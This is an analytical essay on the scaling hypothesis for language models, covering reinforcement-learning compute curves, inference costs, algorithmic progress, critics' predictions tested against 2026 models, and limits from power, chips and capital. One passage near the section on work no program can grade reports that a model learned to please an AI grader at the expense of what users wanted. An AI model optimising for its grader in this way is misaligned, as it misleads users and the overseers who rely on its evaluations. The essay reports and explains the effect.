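Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves, and they have a different shape from the ones for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) comparing ways of doing it. They found that a score on problems like those in training follows an S-shaped curve:

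score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^steepness)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its total possible gain. In an invented example, the start is 20%, the ceiling 80%, the midpoint 10,000 GPU-hours and the steepness 1. The model scores 25% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 10,000 and 75% after 100,000. Another 900,000 GPU-hours add only about 5 points.

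Some of the design choices they tested raised the ceiling, while many others only changed how fast the model approached it. With a stable recipe, they could fit the curve to the early part of a run and predict the rest, and this worked for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A larger base model also had a higher ceiling. So reinforcement learning can be as predictable as pretraining, at least on one kind of task. But a lab that only adds compute to a fixed recipe and base model will eventually stop gaining. The curve also can't predict how well the training carries over to tasks that no program can grade.

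Ord makes a more pessimistic argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using charts that OpenAI published with o1. To raise o1's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to about 80%, OpenAI would need roughly 100 times as much compute for inference or 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning.

Early on, such increases added little to total compute because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of it. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Ten times more reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. Another tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. On this view, the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 came partly from scaling up reinforcement learning while its share of compute was still small, which can't be repeated. The argument assumes that the method stays as inefficient as it was with o1, but Khatri and colleagues'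 comparison of recipes gives some reason to expect better.

### Thinking for longer, and what it costs

Reasoning training also made inference compute much more useful, because the models had learned to use a long chain of thought productively. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much compute. The extra compute roughly halved the error rate, but few customers would have paid for it.

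A lab pays for pretraining once but for inference every time someone uses the model. If a model of GPT-3's size generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, 45 million answers use as much compute as GPT-3's training run. At 200 tokens per answer, it would take 4.5 billion answers. This gives labs a strong incentive to get the same quality from fewer tokens or a smaller model.

The cost of reaching a given score has fallen quickly. GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Two months later, GPT-6.2 Sol got about the same score for $1.01, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher for $4.00. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a larger saving for Astra on a test of multistep professional work, where the new version beat the old one by 5.2 points at less than a third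 of the cost. Some of the savings come from lower prices per token and some from shorter answers.

These savings make it risky to treat high inference costs as a lasting barrier. They also mean that a benchmark score reported without its cost is little evidence of what scale contributed. A score can rise because the developer trained a better model or because someone paid for more computation at inference, and the reason affects how widely people can use the result.

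### Better algorithms

Labs have also found ways to get more from each unit of training compute. One of the most important is the mixture of experts, which splits the feed-forward step of a layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Microsoft's MAI Base 2 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion for any one token, while GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion. MAI Base 2 therefore has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does less than half as much computation per token.

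TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's statement that its pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, another recent mixture-of-experts model. The factor depends on what one measures. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. That upper limit is about 320 times GPT-3's compute and about five times outside estimates of GPT-4's. The gap in ability between GPT-4 and a 2026 Claude model is much too large for a fivefold increase in compute alone to explain.

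Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms is harder than these figures suggest. A widely used 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues is that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) looked for the sources of that gain by removing important innovations from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Together, these innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10. Others, with estimates taken from the literature, accounted for a further factor of less than 10, which leaves most of the gain unexplained.

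They then trained models of different sizes and found that the missing gains depend largely on scale. The biggest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens. As a made-up example, suppose that two designs are equally good at some small amount of compute, and that the newer one's reducible loss falls with an exponent 1.5 times as large. When the newer design gets 100 times that compute, the older one needs 10 times as much as the newer one to match its loss. When the newer design gets 10,000 times the original compute, the older one needs 100 times as much as the newer one. By extrapolating to the largest models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers.

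The transformer would have looked like a modest improvement to anyone who could train only small models, and much of what people call algorithmic progress would not have happened without more compute. The gains from compute also depended on the architecture, because LSTMs trained with the same compute would have been much worse. Since the overall gain needed both, there is no unique way to divide it between them.

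This matters to anyone who expects algorithms to keep improving if compute stops growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines how far the usual measurements would mislead them. Suppose a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that advantage exists only because the run was larger. If the company tries the new methods at 10²⁵, it might find that the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, which is a 2.5-fold gain at constant compute.

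All the numbers in the example are invented. Davidson argues that the bias is small when a lab compares models a few months or a year apart, because compute doesn't grow much in between. It becomes large only in comparisons over many years, like the one Gundlach and colleagues made. Davidson guesses that AI companies use short intervals, and asks them to publish the data so others can check. The argument seems right for a single year's measured gain, but it leaves open whether labs would keep discovering such methods at the same rate without increasingly large runs to try them on.

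### The reading of the scaling hypothesis that fits

From 2023 to 2025, the length of software task that OpenAI's models could complete rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours, although their loss barely moved. Larger pretraining runs alone do not easily explain that gain. Yet anyone who concluded in 2025 that pretraining was finished would have been wrong within months. The broadest reading of scaling, in which labs scale pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference together, fits both observations.

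The scaling hypothesis fits these results partly because it is so permissive. Reasoning training counts as scale because it uses a lot of compute, but researchers also had to work out how to do it, and more than a year passed between GPT-4 and o1. That gives some support to the weak form of the hypothesis, in which large networks are necessary but people have to find the right algorithms piece by piece. However, the idea behind reasoning training was fairly simple and general. OpenAI kept the same kind of network and rewarded it for right answers, without having to add a separate module for logic or planning.

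We could tell the two forms apart if we knew what pretraining would have achieved without the reasoning models. The best evidence is GPT-4.5, which scored 10 index points higher than GPT-4o after a 0.028 fall in loss. If further falls in loss had raised the score at the same rate, a model trained like GPT-4.5 would have matched o3 at a loss of about 0.84, which OpenAI passed in 2026. This estimate extrapolates from a single pair of models whose post-training also differed, so it could easily be far off. But it suggests that reasoning training produced abilities perhaps a year before larger and better pretraining runs would have reached them.

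## Limits that critics predicted, checked against later models

Most critics of scaling predicted that larger language models would still be unable to do specific things, such as reason reliably, learn an unfamiliar game or handle physical objects, and explained why. Few said that models would stop improving altogether. Many of these predictions have since been tested on later models, but the results don't show the effect of scaling alone, because labs also kept adding to the method, most importantly with reasoning training.

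### Abstract reasoning and long chains of steps

nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted most of the case for scaling. Loss would keep falling as models grew, it might fall all the way to the floor, and a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities. The doubt was about speed. The abilities that people mean by general intelligence might depend on the last tiny fraction of loss above the floor, which no affordable training run would reach.

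nostalgebraist had run a blog bot on a series of ever larger models and read tens of thousands of samples. With each step up, the text made sense for a little longer before it collapsed, but no new skill seemed to appear. nostalgebraist's explanation was that training improves a model's worst predictions first, so extra capacity makes it slightly better at everything at once. Future models would write more text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but "little will come of it". (By the time the essay came out, nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed all of it.)

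In a comment on the essay, janus, who writes about language models, argued that gradual improvement can produce sudden competence on tasks with many steps. On a 100-token task, raising reliability per token from 90% to 99.9% raises the chance of success from near zero to about 90%.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, argued against language models on the grounds that their errors compound. If every token carries some risk of taking the answer off course, the chance that a long answer stays right shrinks exponentially with its length. That is true if the risk is constant and mistakes are permanent, but neither condition held. The risk per step fell, and models learned through reasoning training to check their work and drop a bad approach, so their time horizons on software tasks grew from seconds to hours.

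Research mathematics is a hard test of both predictions, since one wrong step can ruin a hundred-page proof. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months of 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. The models did more than search for counterexamples, which made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

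OpenAI released the largest batch in October 2026, publishing results on 372 (9%) of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. It estimates that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, very roughly $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a month earlier the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell whether its failures have anything in common.

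Although nostalgebraist's forecast about abstract reasoning was wrong, another argument in the essay looks better now than it did in 2021. It was that prompting badly underestimates what a model can do, because the model is trained to continue a text rather than to give its best answer. In janus's tests, GPT-3 sorted five numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English and 76% of the time when it looked like Python documentation. This argument also gave readers a reason to doubt the essay's forecast. Researchers find out what a mouse can do by putting food at the end of a maze, and nostalgebraist wrote that they should test language models in a similar way. Reasoning training does something close to this on a huge scale by rewarding right answers.

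### Learning an unfamiliar game

François Chollet, an AI researcher, distinguishes skill from intelligence. With enough examples, a system can become skilled at a task and still be poor at learning a new one, so high exam scores may be weak evidence of general intelligence. In an interview quoted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set the field back five to ten years.

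Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure learning directly. In the first two, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The third, from 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal.

| System | When | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 (standard harness) |
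|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview | December 2024 | 75.7% | | |
| Best entry in the ARC Prize contest | 2025 | | 24% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spring 2026 | | | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | | | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 92.5% | 72.1% | about 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before September 2026 | | | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | | 62.7% |

The contest score comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), and the first score on the third test comes from *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published the GPT-5.5 results in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the Claude Opus 4.8 results in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

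ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra did much better with OpenAI's own adapter than with the standard harness. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model must write down anything it needs to remember. OpenAI's adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort, 99.9% at "high" and 96.7% at "none", so memory between moves mattered far more than extra reasoning.

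News reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. But the higher score is relevant to Chollet's question, because human players remember their earlier moves unaided and developers can use the adapter's features in their own products. Nvidia got a similar result with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had previously scored 30.2% but cleared every level in a harness Nvidia built.

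ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public to see how many actions people need. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games.

When even the best models scored below 1%, Chollet told Fast Company that fast improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That improvement took about five months. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of life does not.

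Chollet's distinction between skill and learning still holds, and nobody would have built such a useful test without it. The evidence also supports him on pretraining, since scores on the first test rose only from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o. The claim that language models were a dead end has held up much less well, because with reasoning training the same kind of network can learn small games faster than most people.

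### Marcus and the Riemann hypothesis

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made the broadest case against scaling. In a 2022 article, he argued that scaling laws are trends that can run out, as Moore's law did, and that larger models would keep failing on cases unlike their training data. According to R&D World, he proposed instead combining neural networks with other components, including symbolic ones that work with explicit rules. He expected language models to lack reliable world models, meaning internal descriptions of what exists and what will happen next.

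While playing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes in a compact notation it had invented for the positions of objects, the lengths of mechanisms and the order of planned moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of arguing for symbolic world models. The result does support Marcus's view that symbols are useful. But Marcus had wanted engineers to design symbolic components into the system, whereas Astra seems to have made up its notation as it went along. OpenAI has published too little about Astra's design to rule out some built-in help.

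On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result amazing but gave several reasons why it doesn't show that AGI has arrived. A brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. The proof ran to 250,000 pages, and mathematicians had so far learned nothing general from it. It also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics written in Lean's language. Medicine and business have no equivalent of either. Marcus compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but turned out to be useful for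 little else.

Some of these points have weakened. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon shortened the proof to 300,000 lines of Lean and, with effort, to 76,000, and that leading mathematicians are beginning to understand it. Alpöge chose the direction, but the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes Claude as far ahead near the end. OpenAI's October results needed much less guidance. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, they came from a single model, mostly on a single prompt. Deep Blue is a poor comparison because it could only play chess, while models like Claude also write software and answer legal questions.

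Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the best reply to Marcus. He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. The two roughly agree about where the methods work best, since Marcus predicted in 2024 that checkable fields would gain the most. They disagree about how much of the world those fields cover. A contract negotiation has no equivalent of a proof checker, but researchers can test whether a training algorithm is faster by running it and measuring the loss. If AI research is mostly testable, the limit Marcus describes may not hold for long.

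Marcus's criticism of reliability has held up better. On a knowledge test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, a big improvement that still leaves the rate very high. In September, Marcus wrote that no AI had yet managed any of ten tasks from a 2024 bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), Marcus granted that reliability might be improving, but doubted that it would improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies are investing. That is a much weaker claim than saying that scaling can't solve the core problems.

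Some versions of the criticism can't be tested against later models. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, February 2026) argues that benchmark success and even correct solutions to open problems are not enough to establish general intelligence. This is reasonable as a point about definitions, but it includes no prediction about what a larger model will be unable to do.

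### Pretraining alone, or language models altogether

A critic whose prediction failed can reply that the labs changed the method. Astra had reasoning training, a harness and a way to keep its reasoning between moves, and Alpöge and Claude had Lean. Someone who said only that more pretraining would be insufficient hasn't been proved wrong. OpenAI's results from GPT-4o to o3 support that claim, because ability rose while loss barely changed.

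This defence works only for the few critics who limited their claims to pretraining. Chollet called language models a dead end. Marcus said the field needed new architectures. LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ..." (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*), and later left Meta to build something else. The word "just" makes his claim hard to refute. But anyone who relied on these three critics to predict where the next large gains would come from would have looked away from language models, which then produced them. Adding reinforcement learning to a language model was a smaller change than any of the three thought necessary.

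Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said that the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Many people wrongly took this to mean that larger runs had stopped producing better models, but the losses of OpenAI's models began to fall steeply a few months later. Research and compute both contributed much to that fall, which fits Sutskever's words quite well.

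Marcus drew a stronger conclusion in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, calling Meta and xAI two hugely expensive failed experiments. His evidence was that, in early 2026, Meta's newest model had disappointed and Elon Musk had admitted that xAI "was not built right". These cases show that money and chips don't guarantee a good model, but they are weak evidence about scaling itself, because a company can waste compute in many ways. By September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index.

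Marcus also wrote *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, which quotes Altman betting that researchers can find another architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Altman doesn't say that AGI depends on finding it, and someone can expect a better architecture without thinking that transformers are about to stop improving.

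### Work that no program can grade

Reasoning training works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on these tasks and on open-ended ones.

Choosing what to research is a good example, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. The test used 92 pairs, keeping only judgements in which the researchers had strong confidence after discussing their disagreements. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match these judgements 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time.

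Guessing would give 50% on average, and with only 92 pairs, a guesser would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tries. So the model did barely better than chance. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The sample is too small to show that models are getting worse at this, but the results show no sign of the rapid gains that models made in mathematics over the same months.

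Matching human taste is not the same as being right, but *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some evidence that models' research ideas aren't better where they differ from researchers' ideas. The study compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models generated from scientific literature up to 2025, with papers people published in 2026. The models' proposals covered the tasks and general methods that people were working on, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI ones furthest behind on their chance of success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they probably weren't better ideas that researchers had missed.

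The same weakness appears in ordinary use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would like. We should expect roughly this if a lab trains a model on open-ended tasks and has another model grade its answers. The training then rewards pleasing the grader, so the model learns the grader's preferences even where they differ from the user's.

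Better graders could fix this, and nothing in the evidence rules them out. But a superhuman AI researcher would itself need to judge research well, so a forecaster who expects one sooner because of the mathematics results should move the date less than those results alone would suggest.

### Learning on the job and from little data

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which supporters of scaling often cite, argued that general methods that use more compute usually beat hand-designed ones. Yet Sutton has publicly praised Marcus for arguing that language models have limits. Sutton himself objects that these models learn by imitating what people wrote, while he thinks an intelligent agent should learn from the consequences of its own actions.

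Labs have partly answered this objection with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. But this learning happens during training, and a released model's parameters normally stay fixed. Unlike a new employee, who improves with practice, such a model handles its thousandth customer complaint with the same parameters as its first.

A model with fixed parameters can still keep notes, as Astra did in ARC-AGI-3. Notes help a lot in a small game, where a page of rules may cover everything worth knowing. They probably help less in a job where much of the skill is hard to put into words. A clear test of Sutton's objection would be to give a model six months of real work, with and without updates to its parameters, and compare the results.

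LeCun's other main argument is that models can't learn enough from text, because most of what people know about the physical world never gets written down. Transformer compares language models, which have read everything about cars but can't drive one, with a teenager in Florida who needs 50 hours of supervised practice for a licence. Waymo's driving system does learn from experience, but it has driven more than 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is over 6 million hours, more than 100,000 times the teenager's practice.

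The comparison overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because the teenager has also spent some sixteen years watching objects move and learning to control a body. Similarly, Astra learned each ARC-AGI-3 game from few actions, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Current systems learn quickly within a familiar kind of problem, but very slowly when they have to acquire the background knowledge from scratch.

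*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a more direct test of physical skill, which Artificial Analysis ran in November 2026. Nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task, during which it could save instructions for itself, and was then tested in rooms with a different layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, including playing a toy piano. All nine models navigated the warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total.

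Grasping was the main problem, as LeCun's argument would lead us to expect, since people rarely describe in words how hard to grip a plate. But scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 on the same test, and GPT-6.2 Astra, about two months newer, scored 71.0. Some of what looks like missing knowledge of the physical world is also due to poor control software. In a separate experiment, the company Robocurve let Astra direct real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original software, taking a median of 16.6 minutes, and in all 10 with better controls, taking a median of 4 minutes.

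### What the critics are building

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is working on world models. A language model predicts the next token, and a similar video model would have to predict every pixel, down to the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), first compresses its input into a more abstract description and then predicts that description, so it can ignore details like the leaves. A second system would take actions, learn from the results and use the world model to test a plan before carrying it out. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a version that Meta built, could on command move particular objects it had never seen before.

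Other start-ups are betting on reinforcement learning with little or no human-written data. Their founders hope to build systems that can learn from a modest amount of experience. Transformer notes that much of this is still theoretical and that planning with world models so far works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

Loading a washing machine would be a good test of the two approaches. If a system built on a world model learned to do it after tens of hours of practice, and could then do it in an unfamiliar kitchen, while language models with far more compute still failed, that would be strong evidence for LeCun's view. If a general language model succeeds first, helped only by better controls, that would remove the best remaining example for the argument that models can't learn enough from text.

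A new architecture could also outperform the transformer as the transformer outperformed the LSTM, with an advantage that grows with compute. A small advantage that grows would matter more than a large fixed one.

The outcome may well be less clear than either test suggests. Google DeepMind, which also builds some of the leading language models, announced plans for large world models at the start of 2025. If a lab combines a world model with a language model and the resulting system can do housework, LeCun could say the language model had lacked a necessary part, while supporters of scaling could say the world model was one more thing to scale.

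## How much more scale money, chips, power and data allow

The compute for GPT-3 cost about $5 million. In 2020 the AI researcher Andy Jones argued that companies could already afford far larger models but hadn't realised they were worth building. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. At GPT-3's prices, a training run 100 times as large would cost $500 million, less than half a percent of the three companies' combined spending. Jones called this an overhang and expected GPT-3 to set off projects of that size within months.

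The money was available, but it took years for anyone to spend it. Nine months later Jones called the argument "shrill" and said that convincing the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder than expected. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 65 times as many as GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that the largest runs of mid-2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 160 times as many as GPT-3.

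Scaling also uses up an overhang. According to *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each needed a $4 to $5 billion system of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A company can reuse such a system for other work, but it is still a large expense.

### Why steady progress needs exponential spending

If a model's score rises by 10 points whenever its training compute grows tenfold, a lab must multiply its compute by ten every year to gain 10 points a year. Recent progress roughly fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the best score on its capability index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while the compute of the largest language-model runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

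Chip performance per dollar grows about 1.49-fold each year, and the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold. Together, these imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the growth Epoch AI measures directly. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from spending more money. If the largest run costs $1 billion one year, the largest run four years later would cost about $150 billion at the same rate of growth.

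As of September 2026, the largest known training run was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. The leading labs keep most of their figures secret, so someone may have done a larger run since. But Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which shows that a lab can lead without doing the largest training runs.

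Anthropic could have afforded more. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But much of a lab's compute goes to serving customers and running experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes labs testing many training recipes before they commit to a long, expensive run. It adds that Grok 4 used a record amount of pretraining data but wasn't judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

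### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run technically feasible by 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ operations. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated each limit on scale separately.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
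| Power from sites across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit depends directly on the number of layers, because they have to run in order. Each layer adds at least 110 microseconds per batch of training text on typical hardware, so a deeper model gets through fewer batches in a given time, however many chips it runs on. But training runs will reach the other limits before this one.

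The estimate assumed that the largest run would keep growing fourfold a year from 5 × 10²⁵, reaching about 8 × 10²⁶ in mid-2026. Grok 4 was well ahead of that path when it came out, but no larger run has become public since, so the largest known run is now slightly behind. The supply of chips and power has kept up with the estimate better than the largest known run has.

### Power

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last 3 times as long. That leaves a 200-fold increase in power, to about 6 gigawatts. In 2024, all the data centers of Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the US, had 5 gigawatts between them.

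Companies have covered part of that distance quickly. According to Epoch AI, a site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana has about 1.1 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's entire fleet grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and that its computing power grew about 17-fold. By July 2026, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

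Electricity grids expand much more slowly than this. Dominion, Northern Virginia's largest utility, was planning in 2024 for data center power to grow by 10 to 15% a year. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, while the most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five. A company can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, or split a run among sites on different grids. Epoch AI thought gas or solar plants could supply much more power within three to five years of a decision to build them, at about 40% of the cost of the chips they would power. Power is therefore mostly a problem of lead time, and a company that wants several extra gigawatts for a run in 2030 has to commit to them by about now.

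### Chips and memory

In 2024, shortages of packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the production of AI chips. Packaging joins the processor to this memory, which manufacturers had nearly sold out of until 2026. Silicon wafers were less of a problem, since 2 million H100s would have used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip.

Epoch AI expected the number of chips to grow by 30 to 100% a year and each new chip to be 44% faster than one from the year before. Together, these would multiply new computing power by 1.9 to 2.9 each year. Epoch AI puts the actual figure since 2024 at about 2.5, in the upper half of that range.

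The computing power of the largest single site has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need the equivalent of almost 20 million. If the record kept doubling every seven months, one site would reach that level by early 2029. Announced plans fall short of this pace. The largest site listed for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, compared with about 6 million if the trend continued from Colossus 2.

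Chip production alone probably won't stop the fivefold annual growth in training compute before 2030. That growth can't continue forever if new chips provide only 2.5 times as much compute each year, because the largest run's share of the world's chips would have to double every year. But the share starts small. Training Grok 4 would take about 145,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of 11 to 17 million H100-equivalents. Grok 4's run would have taken about 1% of that. If the share doubled every year, it would take between four and five years to reach the 26% that Epoch AI's power estimate allowed for one run.

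Labs have also lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that a run shouldn't last longer than about nine months, because the lab would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless labs added chips faster than they do now.

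### Money

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion only because outside suppliers were delivering computing capacity late.

With Oracle included, five companies had $230.4 billion of capital spending in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to the filings reviewed in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft's operations generated enough to cover its spending. The five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, and Bank of America thinks such spending could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to the Italian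 outlet LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

Investors are getting nervous. In a November survey reported by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of these companies to announce a cut within six months. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed mid-year, all at large US companies, planned to cut their own AI budget. *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), from the Chinese-language 聯合新聞網, reports that Alphabet expects to spend clearly more in 2027, but that Oracle expects its spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029.

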